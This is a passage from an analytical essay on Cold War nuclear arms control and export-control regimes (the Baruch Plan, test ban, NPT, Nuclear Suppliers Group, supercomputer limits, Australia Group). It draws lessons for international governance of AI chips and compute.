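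The State Department meanwhile asked a group of consultants to design a control system. The most influential was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory. Their March 1946 report is named after Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The consultants saw "no prospect for security" in a ban that relied on inspection alone (quoted in HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*). If countries kept their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to work out what each plant was for.

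The consultants therefore wanted a UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, to own every uranium mine and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Inspectors would no longer need to judge intentions, because any national enrichment plant would be a violation. Countries could still run power reactors under licence. The agency would spread its plants around the world, so that no country would gain a large advantage by seizing the ones on its territory if the system collapsed. Proposals to gather AI chips into internationally monitored sites follow much the same reasoning.

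The scheme had a technical flaw. The consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope of the same element, so that nobody could easily use the fuel in a bomb. Other scientists objected within weeks, and the method has never worked well enough to rely on. The report also didn't specify what would happen to the existing American bombs, and under its plan the United States could keep making them until the agency was running.

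### The Baruch Plan and the vote of December 1946

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress found him acceptable. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the commission that it faced a choice "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. He had toughened the consultants' scheme so that violators would face swift punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Private companies would keep much of the mining and refining. The first step would be a survey of Soviet uranium and facilities, before the United States gave up anything comparable.

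Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and each would punish violators under its own laws. Measures to check compliance would come only after the ban took effect, according to the US Department of Energy's official history, *International Control*. Each plan required the other side to take the larger risk first. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, complained that Moscow had only two things to bargain with, information about the state of its research and about the size of its uranium deposits. Baruch was asking for both before Washington decided whether to continue.

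Soviet leaders had several reasons to refuse the Baruch Plan. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, he opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet territory, and he regarded the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, from the autumn of 1946. In November Molotov suggested adding international inspection to the Soviet proposal, because the Americans were attacking Moscow for saying nothing about it, and Stalin agreed. This was probably propaganda. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

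On paper, though, the gap had narrowed by the end of December, when Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make day-to-day decisions by majority vote. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) described the veto over punishments as the only major disagreement left. The commission adopted the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and Kihss called the result a triumph for the American plan. (Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but it was the commission's vote on what to send there.) The plan then stalled in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Six months later, the magazine Time reported that no agreement was in sight.

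The veto can't have been the real obstacle because, as Wallace and others pointed out, if a great power broke the treaty, the remaining members could respond as they liked, including by war, whatever the Council's rules said. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each probably enough to produce it. They apply Coe and Vaynman's argument about inspections and find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given Washington enough information without looking to Moscow like a threat to its survival. They think better diplomacy would not have saved the plan, and that only very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945, might have.

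American support for international control was also weak. Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He was confident because the United States and its allies were secretly buying up uranium, and in December 1945 he claimed they controlled 97% of world output. The Soviet Union used low-grade ore and mines in Eastern Europe, and tested a bomb less than four years later. By then Groves had weakened support for control by persuading Truman that the monopoly would last. Officials who expect a long lead have little reason to give it up for a shared limit. Controls on AI chips could have the same effect in Washington if officials overestimate how long the controls will hold China back.

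In August 1946 the United States adopted a domestic law, the Atomic Energy Act, which among other things stopped it from sharing bomb technology, even with Britain. A year after Hiroshima, the UN commission could not agree on international control, and the United States was unilaterally denying the technology to other countries.

### An audience at Bikini

In July 1946, while the commission was still meeting, the United States staged something close to the demonstration Franck's committee had wanted. It exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, with a fleet of old and captured warships as targets. The State Department (1946) invited two official observers and a journalist from each of the other countries on the commission. Truman had postponed the first test from May to July because the original date would have clashed with the UN talks, according to the National Security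 Archive (2016). The test took place twelve days after Gromyko's counterproposal.

People in Washington disagreed about whether the tests would help. Some senators feared that a grandiose display would increase tension. Conant thought the Russians would be more likely to accept control if the United States stayed strong and kept producing bombs.

The first bomb missed its aiming point and sank five ships. Journalists watching from 20 miles away treated it as almost a dud. Simon Alexandrov, one of the two Soviet observers, pointed at the cloud, shrugged and said "Not so much", according to Time's *Test for Mankind*. He was in charge of uranium for the Soviet bomb project, and he told an American scientist that the test was meant to frighten the Soviets, who were "not afraid". He had reason to sound unimpressed, so his remarks are poor evidence of what Soviet leaders privately thought. The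 Soviet press also presented the results as a disappointment.

The second bomb, on 25 July, exploded under water and threw up a column more than a mile high. A participant wrote in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Operation Crossroads* (1946) that few Americans listened to the live broadcast, and that after the first test the bomb had become "a pretty dead story". A film of the tests had more effect in Paris, where delegates to the postwar peace conference left the cinema in silence. But Time reported that a Belgrade newspaper called the screening "atomic diplomacy".

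The most alarming result was the radioactive spray from the underwater explosion, which contaminated the target ships so badly that the navy had to abandon its attempt to clean them. The military's evaluation board concluded that atomic and other weapons could depopulate vast areas of the earth. It called for American superiority and for Congress to let presidents wage preventive war on countries developing the bomb. It did not recommend international control. The report stayed secret until 1975.

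The Bikini tests resemble the imagined AI test on a power grid, in that foreigners were invited and no casualties were intended. They had no visible effect on the negotiations. This is only weak evidence against the shock-driven model, because everyone already knew from Hiroshima what an atomic bomb could do. The new information was about contamination, and most of it was in classified reports.

### The Soviet test and the hydrogen bomb

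The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 without announcing it. An American aircraft picked up the debris a few days later, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. The forum post *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* says the test effectively ended the chance of creating a central atomic authority, but that chance was already small, since the UN commission had stopped work in July.

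That autumn, the US government debated whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. A scientific advisory committee under Oppenheimer opposed a crash programme. Two of its members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested first inviting other countries to pledge not to develop such a weapon. They thought outsiders could probably detect a test, so the pledge would not need inspectors. Truman never made the offer. He reportedly asked his advisers only whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, and on 31 January 1950, five months after the Soviet atomic test, he ordered the work to continue.

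The United States tested a full hydrogen bomb in 1952 and the Soviet Union in 1955. By Zaidi and Dafoe's figures, the number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959. The rivalry view explains this episode better than the other views do. The inspection problem that Coe and Vaynman describe was less severe than in 1946, because the limit would have applied to something visible from abroad. Truman still preferred to race because he expected Stalin to race too.

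### Fallout and the campaign for a test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States carried out Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini. The yield was 15 megatons, about two and a half times what the bomb's designers expected and a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. Japanese scientists analysed the ash and published their findings, so this time the American government could not keep the contamination secret.

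Bravo was a demonstration and an accident, and it put nuclear testing on the international agenda as a separate problem. A month later the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, asked the nuclear powers for a "standstill agreement" on tests. Tens of millions of Japanese signed petitions. In May 1955 the Soviet Union included an end to testing in a broad disarmament proposal, and in September the United States suspended all its earlier disarmament offers. Clemens and Griffiths (1965) treat the two moves together in *Negotiations and Propaganda, 1954–1964*, as a Soviet "Demarche" and an American "Reservation".

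Talks limited to nuclear testing began in 1958, and most of the argument was about verification. That summer Western and Soviet scientists agreed in Geneva that about 170 control posts on land and ten ships could detect most tests above roughly five kilotons. The three nuclear powers then stopped testing while their diplomats worked on a treaty. Within months new American data showed that underground explosions were harder to detect than the scientists had thought. A physicist at the RAND Corporation also calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavern.

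A nuclear explosion in the air scatters debris that aircraft can collect thousands of miles away. An underground explosion produces only a tremor, which can look like one of the many small earthquakes that occur each year. Inspectors would have to visit the site to be sure which it was. American officials wanted up to 20 visits a year. Soviet officials regarded inspectors as spies and in July 1960 offered three.

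Negotiators had an obvious way around this, which was to ban only the tests that outsiders could detect. Both sides had proposed versions of it before the Cuban crisis:

| Date | Proposal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 1959 | President Eisenhower offers to ban tests in the atmosphere first | The Soviet Union refuses |
| September 1961 | Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offer to stop atmospheric tests without inspections | The Soviet Union, which has just resumed testing, refuses |
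| November 1961 | The Soviet Union proposes a ban everywhere except underground, without inspectors, plus an unpoliced pause in underground tests | The United States and Britain reject the pause |
| August 1962 | The United States and Britain table the full text of a ban everywhere except underground, without inspectors | The Soviet Union refuses unless underground tests also pause |

By the end of August 1962, the main remaining dispute about a partial ban was whether underground testing should also pause. The United States would not accept another pause it could not check, because the Soviet Union had ended the last one with a large series of tests that it had evidently prepared in advance.

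### What the Cuban crisis changed

Seven weeks later American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came closer to nuclear war than at any other time. The crisis was a shock that taught leaders how easily they could lose control of events. It was hardly a capability demonstration, since it did not show that a new weapon was possible.

Kennedy and Khrushchev both turned to the test ban at once. In his letter of 28 October 1962, the day the crisis eased, Kennedy named it as a priority. In December Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, roughly what he had offered in 1960 and later withdrawn. The Americans lowered their demand to seven. Neither side would move further, and a complete ban failed again. In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a partial ban without the pause in underground testing. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the treaty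 in only ten days in Moscow, working largely from the 1962 draft, and their governments signed it on 5 August.

As Young's hypothesis predicts, the crisis thus seems to have broken a deadlock, within about ten months. It did not supply the treaty's text or solve the inspection problem, which limited the treaty to a partial ban. Other pressures also favoured a treaty. Both countries had just finished their largest series of atmospheric tests and had less need for more. Khrushchev was quarrelling openly with China, whose delegates were in Moscow for failing talks in the month the treaty was negotiated. Without the crisis, a partial ban might well have followed within a few years, although I would not expect it in 1963.

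The crisis also led to the Washington–Moscow hotline, which the two governments agreed to set up in June 1963. The hotline directly addressed the delays during the crisis, when some messages had taken hours to arrive, and it required no inspection. American officials had suggested faster communications the year before, but it took the crisis to get an agreement.

The test ban reduced fallout, but the arms race continued with underground tests. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China refused to sign.

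### Sputnik and the Outer Space Treaty

The launch of Sputnik on 4 October 1957 immediately set off a race. Within a year, Congress had created a civilian space agency, NASA, and approved large sums for science education. The Pentagon had also founded a new agency for advanced research. These were domestic measures, so they count as no response on a scale of international commitments.

Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, told Eisenhower that the Russians might have done the United States an unintended favour. By sending a satellite over other countries without permission, they had helped to establish that any country could do so. The United States was secretly planning spy satellites that would need the same freedom.

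Diplomacy on space began before Sputnik. In January 1957 the United States proposed at the UN that countries use objects in outer space only for peaceful purposes, with international inspection. After Sputnik the General Assembly set up a committee on space, and in 1963 called on all states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of January 1967, more than nine years after Sputnik, made this rule binding and also banned military bases on the Moon.

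The treaty did not ban the uses of space that had frightened Americans in 1957. Missiles could still carry nuclear warheads through space, and military satellites could still fly over any country. It banned nuclear weapons in orbit, which both militaries had come to regard as expensive and less accurate than missiles on the ground. In Tan's terms, the prize for winning that race was small. The treaty allowed visits to bases on the Moon, but none existed, and it provided no inspection of satellites or launch sites. Rivals can apparently agree without much verification when neither wants the weapon badly, but that is unlikely to be true of advanced AI.

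### The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The immediate origin of the IAEA was a speech by Eisenhower in December 1953, though Chesterman traces the agency to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Eisenhower spoke of hydrogen bombs and the Soviet Union's recent thermonuclear test, and proposed an agency to which the nuclear powers would give uranium for peaceful use. The Soviet Union objected at first that power reactors would spread the means to make bombs, then joined the talks. The agency began work in July 1957.

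The International Atomic Energy Agency was far weaker than the body the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had wanted. It owned no mines and placed no limits on countries that already had bombs. Its inspectors checked only that countries receiving nuclear help did not use it for weapons. On the common scale, the agency is closest to a supplier regime. The demonstrations of 1945 to 1953 made governments want some control, but governments reached agreement mainly by removing everything that would have restricted the superpowers.

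The central bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also predates China's first nuclear test, on 16 October 1964, which showed that a poor country could build a bomb. Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958. In December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution containing the bargain, under which countries with nuclear weapons would not hand them over and other countries would not acquire them. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the treaty 44 months after China's test.

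China's test affected American policy. Within weeks President Johnson appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, which advised him to give non-proliferation a much higher priority. He did not adopt its advice immediately. The main obstacle to a treaty was a planned NATO fleet with jointly controlled nuclear missiles, which Moscow feared would give West Germany access to the bomb. The superpowers made rapid progress only in late 1966, after Washington gave up on the fleet. China's test probably brought the Non-Proliferation Treaty forward, but it is hard to argue that the test caused it.

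A slower change may have mattered more. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping other countries from getting the bomb. They had no such common position in 1946, when the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union wanted it. The treaty also relied on existing IAEA inspectors to check the countries without bombs, but no inspectors checked the superpowers' commitment not to pass weapons to others. India refused to sign and tested a nuclear device in 1974.

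### What the period favours

The table gives the time from each shock to the outcome historians most often connect with it. A dash means no rules followed.

| Shock and outcome | Lag in years | Place on the common scale | Talks already under way? | Do the rules match the shock? | Do records cite the shock? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, UN commission | 0.5 | Communication channel | No | Yes | Yes |
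| Hiroshima, IAEA | 12.0 | Closest to a supplier regime | Earlier talks had failed | Loosely | Partly, alongside later bombs |
| Bikini, nothing | – | No response | Yes | – | – |
| Soviet test, American hydrogen bomb | 0.4 | No response | They had lapsed | – | Yes, as a reason to arm |
| Castle Bravo, test ban | 9.4 | Binding shared limit | Not on testing alone | Yes | Yes, especially in the 1950s |
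| Cuban crisis, hotline | 0.7 | Communication channel | Only a proposal | Yes | Yes |
| Cuban crisis, test ban | 0.8 | Binding shared limit | Yes, with a full draft | Loosely | Yes |
| Sputnik, Outer Space Treaty | 9.3 | Binding shared limit | Proposals existed | Loosely | Yes for the UN committee, less for the treaty |
| China's test, Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3.7 | Binding shared limit, verified for states without bombs | Yes | Partly | Yes, in Washington |

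The strong version of the shock-driven model fits these cases poorly. No capability demonstration in the table led to a binding limit within a year, and the fastest limit took more than three years. The quick results were communication channels and new weapons. Young's more cautious claim fits better, because the Cuban crisis probably did break a deadlock, although a draft text had been proposed before the crisis.

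Rivals also reached at least one agreement in these years without a shock to prompt it. In December 1959 the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, which banned military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent and let members inspect one another's stations at any time. The treaty grew out of scientific cooperation. Neither superpower had much to hide in Antarctica, so full inspection posed little risk to either.

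The rivalry view explains the first years after 1945 and the reaction to Sputnik, but it does not easily explain why two governments that had just confronted each other over Cuba accepted a limit on their own testing in 1963. The gradual model explains why that limit excluded underground tests. It explains the date less well, since the partial ban was as easy to check in 1959 as in 1963. On the whole, the period best supports the view that preparation decides the outcome, though the inspection problem described by the gradual model determined what diplomats could usefully prepare. For compute, the closest parallel to the draft of August 1962 would be a finished agreement that covers only what each side can already check from outside, such as the construction of very large data centres.

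## Export controls on nuclear technology and supercomputers

Controls on AI chips have two close precedents. Since the 1970s, the states that make nuclear equipment have coordinated what they sell, mainly through the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). From the 1980s, the United States and Japan tried to keep the fastest computers from the Soviet Union, China and several other countries. India's 1974 nuclear test is the usual explanation for the NSG, which still exists. No comparable event prompted the supercomputer controls, and the United States relaxed its limits almost a thousandfold between 1994 and 2002. However, exporters had agreed on most of their nuclear list before India's test, and computers changed much faster than reactors, so the contrast supports the shock-driven model less than it seems to.

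### What exporters had agreed before the test

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its members to attach safeguards to certain nuclear exports. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in civilian use. The requirement covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or using such material, but the treaty doesn't define the phrase. In 1971 fifteen exporting states began meeting informally in Vienna, chaired by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to settle what it meant. They also wanted common export terms so that a lax exporter could not take orders away from a careful one.

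The Zangger Committee seems to have agreed on its export list before India's test, although sources date its work differently. The committee's paper for the treaty's 2026 review conference puts the consensus in 1972 (Zangger Committee, 2026), while NTI's *Zangger Committee* dates the two memoranda containing the rules to 14 August 1974, three months after the test. A secret American plan, the National Security Council Under Secretaries' Committee's *Action Plan for Implementing NSDM 235* (1974), reported on 25 March 1974, eight weeks before the test, that "three years of hard bargaining" had produced an agreed list. The list covered nine reactor items, such as pressure vessels and heavy water, and complete plants for making fuel, reprocessing it and enriching uranium. The August date therefore seems to mark the list's formal acceptance.

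Exporters called their list of controlled nuclear items a "trigger list" because selling anything on it triggered three conditions. The buyer could not use the material for nuclear explosives, had to accept IAEA safeguards on it, and could resell it only to states that also accepted safeguards.

The American plan acknowledged that the list covered equipment but not know-how, that France had joined neither the treaty nor the committee, and that several members would not finally accept the list until France did. At worst, it warned, the whole arrangement could collapse. It recommended talks with other suppliers about enrichment and reprocessing, the two processes that yield material for bombs. American officials had therefore proposed supplier talks before India's nuclear test gave them a new reason to, although they had in mind a series of small consultations rather than a permanent group.

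### The secret meetings in London

India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974 and called it peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied without safeguards in the 1950s, and the United States had provided heavy water for the reactor. A month later, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told the Canadian foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" as well.

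*Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), by the historian William Burr for the National Security Archive, traces what followed the test. Kissinger and President Nixon had been dismissive of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but at a staff meeting on 2 August Kissinger took up the idea of a suppliers' conference. He chose a small, quiet meeting over a large public one, probably because a few governments would find it easier to agree. The test also changed officials' expectations about the spread of nuclear weapons. In February 1975, the head of the American arms control agency warned President Ford that Taiwan could probably build a bomb in five years and South Korea and Argentina in ten. *Forum on "Aspects of the Global Nuclear Order in the 1970s"* (Maddux, Lüscher and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the warning.

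The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, West Germany and the Soviet Union to talks on nuclear exports. Moscow agreed fairly easily, but West Germany would not come without France, and Japan probably would not either. French diplomats feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves, or being outvoted and then blamed for the spread of nuclear weapons. President Ford raised the matter with the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, in December 1974. France attended only after Kissinger promised in writing that the group would decide by consensus, leave existing contracts alone and keep its meetings confidential. The seven governments first met in London in April 1975.

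French officials had predicted that the talks would produce "the least common denominator", and the American negotiator, George Vest, replied that this was the nature of such talks. The main dispute was over how far safeguards should reach. If a country imported one reactor and built another itself, project safeguards would cover only the imported reactor, while full-scope safeguards would cover both. Canada wanted the full-scope rule. France refused because the rule amounted to imposing the obligations of a treaty it had rejected. Britain's compromise, which would have extended safeguards to any plant that handled safeguarded material, also failed. Kissinger declined to press France because it might have withdrawn altogether.

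West Germany was defending its own large contract, a 1975 agreement to sell Brazil reactors together with enrichment and reprocessing technology. The United States wanted to require suppliers to help run any enrichment or reprocessing plant they exported, but it met strong opposition, and the final text only encouraged the practice. The promise about existing contracts protected the Brazilian deal anyway. It also covered a French contract to build a reprocessing plant in Pakistan, which the United States got France to abandon through separate pressure.

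The seven governments agreed on guidelines in November 1975, eighteen months after the test. Buyers had to promise not to make any nuclear explosive, including a "peaceful" one, and to guard their plants against theft. They needed the supplier's permission to enrich uranium above 20% in an imported plant. Exporters would show "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's own account, *Why was the NSG created?*, the group adopted the Zangger trigger list as an annex. It also added controls on know-how, such as how to run a centrifuge plant.

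By 1978 fifteen governments, including East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, had accepted the guidelines. Leaks had fed suspicions that the group was a secret cartel, and in February of that year it let the IAEA publish the guidelines. Hatz notes that critics make a similar complaint about AI proposals that rely on a club of technologically advanced states.

India's test did much to bring about this outcome. The guidelines closely match the gaps it revealed, since they would have required safeguards on the Canadian reactor and a promise not to carry out any nuclear explosion. American records cite the test repeatedly. It prompted a reluctant Secretary of State to act, and within a year France and the Soviet Union were attending the same talks. But the list did not come from the test, nor did the test change France's position on full-scope safeguards.

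### The quiet years

The NSG met in full in September 1977 and did not meet again until March 1991. The National Security Archive attributes the break to disagreements within the group over what to do next. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart 2025), which draws on British government files, adds that the United States had also lost interest. President Carter cared most about reprocessing and started a separate international study of it in 1977. Joseph Nye, who published his work on nuclear learning ten years later, was the official responsible at the time. He told Stewart that the study had in effect shelved the safeguards dispute. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union wanted more meetings, but France thought they would only annoy developing countries.

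The guidelines remained in force, but the lack of meetings mattered because of dual-use goods, which have industrial as well as nuclear uses. Pakistan was buying such goods across Europe to build centrifuges. One item was the inverter, which controls the frequency of an electric current. Lifts and factory machines use inverters, and high-frequency types can drive centrifuges. British officials suspected as early as 1976 that Pakistan was looking for them.

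Britain had no group in which to raise the matter. In 1978 it put inverters under its own export controls, although a trade official doubted this would work and feared it would hurt ordinary exports. It then approached other manufacturing countries one at a time. Controls on dual-use goods spread slowly and unevenly, while Pakistan's enrichment programme went ahead. Stewart thinks the NSG would probably have coordinated these controls if it had kept meeting. That is plausible, though France could still have blocked them, and some suppliers might have refused to restrict such common goods.

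The Zangger Committee, which was created because of a treaty clause rather than an alarming event, was more active than the NSG for thirteen years. It added heavy-water plants to its list in 1978, then more detail on centrifuges in 1984, reprocessing in 1985 and another enrichment method in 1990. In 1981 Britain took its proposal on centrifuge components to the committee instead of the NSG. The committee could do only a limited amount, however, because its mandate covered only equipment made specially for nuclear use.

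### Iraq, the dual-use list and the exemption for India

The full discovery of Iraq's hidden nuclear programme can explain why the NSG's talks moved quickly once the group had reconvened, but not why it reconvened. Most accounts say the discovery revived the group, and Stewart calls it the primary driver. However, the group met in The Hague on 5–7 March 1991, after a working group in February. The United Nations did not order Iraq to accept special inspections until April, and inspectors uncovered the large enrichment effort that summer. Before the March meeting, governments already knew that Iraq had been trying to buy nuclear parts, and the Gulf War had made that more alarming.

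Suppliers moved quickly. A working group on dual-use goods met four times in nine months, and in April 1992 the NSG adopted a dual-use list with separate guidelines. Its chairman, Carlton Thorne, later said that suppliers had known about the dual-use problem before the war, and that the war gave the initiative enough support for an early agreement. At the same April meeting, the NSG finally made full-scope safeguards a condition of new exports to states without nuclear weapons. It also set up annual meetings and began sharing information about sales that members had refused.

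France made the change on safeguards possible. By March 1991 it had let other governments know that it would accept the full-scope rule, and it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1992. Iraq contributed to this, but so did the end of the Cold War, which gave France less reason to stay outside the treaty. The United States and Germany had also adopted the rule on their own by then. A committee of the treaty's review conference had called for it in 1990, the year before inspectors uncovered Iraq's enrichment effort. As with the Cuban crisis and the test ban, the shock seems to have sped up an agreement whose terms governments had discussed for years.

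The full-scope rule lasted sixteen years without a major exception. In 2005 the United States, which wanted India as a strategic partner, offered it civilian nuclear trade, although India had never joined the treaty and had tested weapons again in 1998. In September 2008, after heavy American pressure on reluctant members such as Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, the NSG agreed by consensus to exempt India, whose earlier test had led to the group's creation. In return, India promised to separate its civilian and military plants, accept safeguards on the civilian ones and continue its moratorium on testing. The NSG survived this exception, the largest to its rules, but the United States had shown that a powerful member could get the rule changed if it wanted to trade with a country enough.

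### CoCom and the supercomputer

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in Paris in 1950. Through it, the United States and its main allies restricted sales of weapons, nuclear goods and advanced industrial technology to the Soviet bloc. Like the NSG, it had no treaty, but it was stricter. Stewart notes that each member could veto the others' exports, and that French officials in 1975 wanted to avoid a nuclear version of CoCom. No single demonstration created CoCom. Washington had begun restricting its own exports in 1948, and the allies were already discussing joint controls when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

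Only American and Japanese companies built the fastest computers in the mid-1980s, so the two governments made a separate arrangement to control sales of these machines, including sales outside the Soviet bloc. The governments consulted each other about sensitive sales and made some buyers accept guards, usage logs and limits on who could log in. Proposals to monitor AI data centres include similar conditions.

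India wanted a Cray X-MP/24 for weather forecasting, but Washington would approve only a less powerful model, with restrictions on its use. India bought the smaller machine. In 1988 it also founded a state computing centre, which by 1991 had built a parallel computer, the PARAM 8000, from British chips called transputers. India had not matched the best American machines, but it had shown that a buyer facing export controls could build a useful computer from parts that anyone could buy.

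In 1991 CoCom began to measure computers by composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials calculated this from a machine's specifications and did not need to test it. For a single processor, they multiplied the number of operations per second by an adjustment for word length, the number of bits in each operation:

*TP* = *R* × (1/3 + *WL*/96)

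Here *R* is the rate in MTOPS and *WL* is the word length. A 64-bit processor therefore counted at its full rate and a 32-bit processor at two-thirds of its rate. If several processors shared a memory, the first counted in full and each of the others at 75%.

The table gives the American limits, taken from Commerce Department rules and presidential announcements. The first two rows show the level at which a computer officially counted as a supercomputer. The others show the level above which a seller needed an individual licence to export to about 50 countries, including China, India and Russia.

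| Date | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Until early 1994 | 195 | 195 |
| Early 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |
| April 2006 | New measure | New measure |

Between early 1994 and January 2002, the limit rose from 1,500 to 190,000 MTOPS, a factor of about 127. On average, it doubled roughly every 14 months, faster than the 18 to 24 months usually quoted for chip improvement.

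### Why the limits kept rising

Ordinary chips eventually exceeded the performance limits set by export controls on supercomputers. In the 1980s supercomputers were rare and used specially designed processors, so officials could restrict them without affecting the rest of the computer trade. By the late 1990s, mass-produced processors were approaching the same speeds. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as the first personal computer that the American government classed as a weapon, because it exceeded one of the export limits then in force. A government that kept such a limit would have had to license exports of ordinary desktop computers.

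Buyers could also combine small machines into large ones. In 1994 two NASA researchers, Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker, linked 16 ordinary processors with standard networking equipment to make a cheap parallel computer. Many others copied the design. In 2003 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Apple desktops, each well below the limit of 190,000 MTOPS, and the cluster ranked as the third-fastest computer in the world.

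Larger commercial machines were also hard to control because many were modular, so buyers could add processors later. If each processor rates 500 MTOPS, sixteen of them sharing a memory rate 500 + 15 × 375, or 6,125 MTOPS, which is under the 1995 civilian limit of 7,000. Adding eight more raises the total to 9,125. The rules covered such upgrades, but an exporter could hardly know what a buyer did with extra circuit boards after delivery.

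Foreign supply is a weaker explanation than officials claimed. Before the 1995 change, the Commerce and Defense departments commissioned a study from researchers at Stanford. The researchers judged that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS could already no longer be controlled, and that the same would be true of machines of 7,000 by 1997. In 1998 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, objected that the study had little evidence for this. American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the market abroad, and Japan and the European producers had similar controls. The auditors were probably right about complete machines in the mid-1990s. Their objection was less convincing on the spread of components, which mattered more each year.

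Coordination among the suppliers also loosened. CoCom closed in March 1994 because its members no longer had a common enemy. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, included Russia and let each member decide its own sales, with no veto for the others. American computer companies lobbied hard for higher limits. The technology made the old limits hard to defend, but politics probably influenced how quickly Washington gave them up.

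The United States kept loosening its controls on computer exports despite alarming news. Early in 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister announced that nuclear weapons laboratories had acquired American computers, which their makers had sold without licences. Congress responded that November by requiring companies to notify the government before selling anything above 2,000 MTOPS to the restricted group of countries. In May 1999 a congressional committee warned that China might be using American computers in its weapons programme, but President Clinton raised the limits again five weeks later. The response to the 1997 scandal caused some delay, because he had to give Congress six months' notice before the new notification level took effect.

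Governments eventually replaced the measure because it counted many kinds of theoretical operation, which made cheap mass-market processors look more dangerous than specialised machines that did scientific work better. In 2006 the United States adopted "adjusted peak performance", which the Wassenaar members had agreed on the year before. The new measure counted only high-precision arithmetic, and multiplied the speed of specialised vector processors by 0.9 and that of other processors by 0.3. It generally excluded machines that a buyer had linked with ordinary networking. The first limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second, which a machine with ordinary processors reached at 2.5 trillion and a vector machine at about 0.83 trillion. The new measure was better at singling out unusual machines, but commercial computers still caught up with its limits, which had risen to 29 trillion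 by 2018.

### The Australia Group

The Australia Group is a useful third case because it began with a shock but dealt with chemicals. In March 1984 United Nations investigators confirmed that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. Western companies had sold Iraq some of the ingredients. Several governments restricted these chemicals separately, but their lists differed, so a buyer refused in one country could try another. Australia proposed a common approach, and fifteen countries met in Brussels in June 1985.

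The Australia Group was a response to Iraq's use of chemical weapons and the discovery of who had supplied it. Chemical weapons were almost seventy years old by then, so the attack did not demonstrate a new capability. The obvious remedy was for suppliers to restrict their own exports, which required nothing from Iraq. The group began with a handful of chemicals, controlled more than fifty by the early 1990s, and added biological agents and equipment. It still meets and, like the NSG, is an informal supplier regime that works by consensus, but Russia and China have never been members.

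The ingredients these controls target also change slowly. Chemists still make sarin, a nerve agent discovered in 1938, from some of the same substances, and they would need them even in a faster or cheaper chemical plant. Many of these substances have ordinary industrial uses, so exporters need licences for legitimate trade, but advances in technology don't force governments to drop items from the list every year or two.

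### Whether the shock or the technology explains the difference

The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the supercomputer controls differ in both origin and technology, so comparing only these two can't show which difference matters. Adding the Zangger Committee and the Australia Group to the comparison helps separate the two explanations.

| Arrangement | What set it off | How fast the controlled goods changed | What happened |
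|---|---|---|---|
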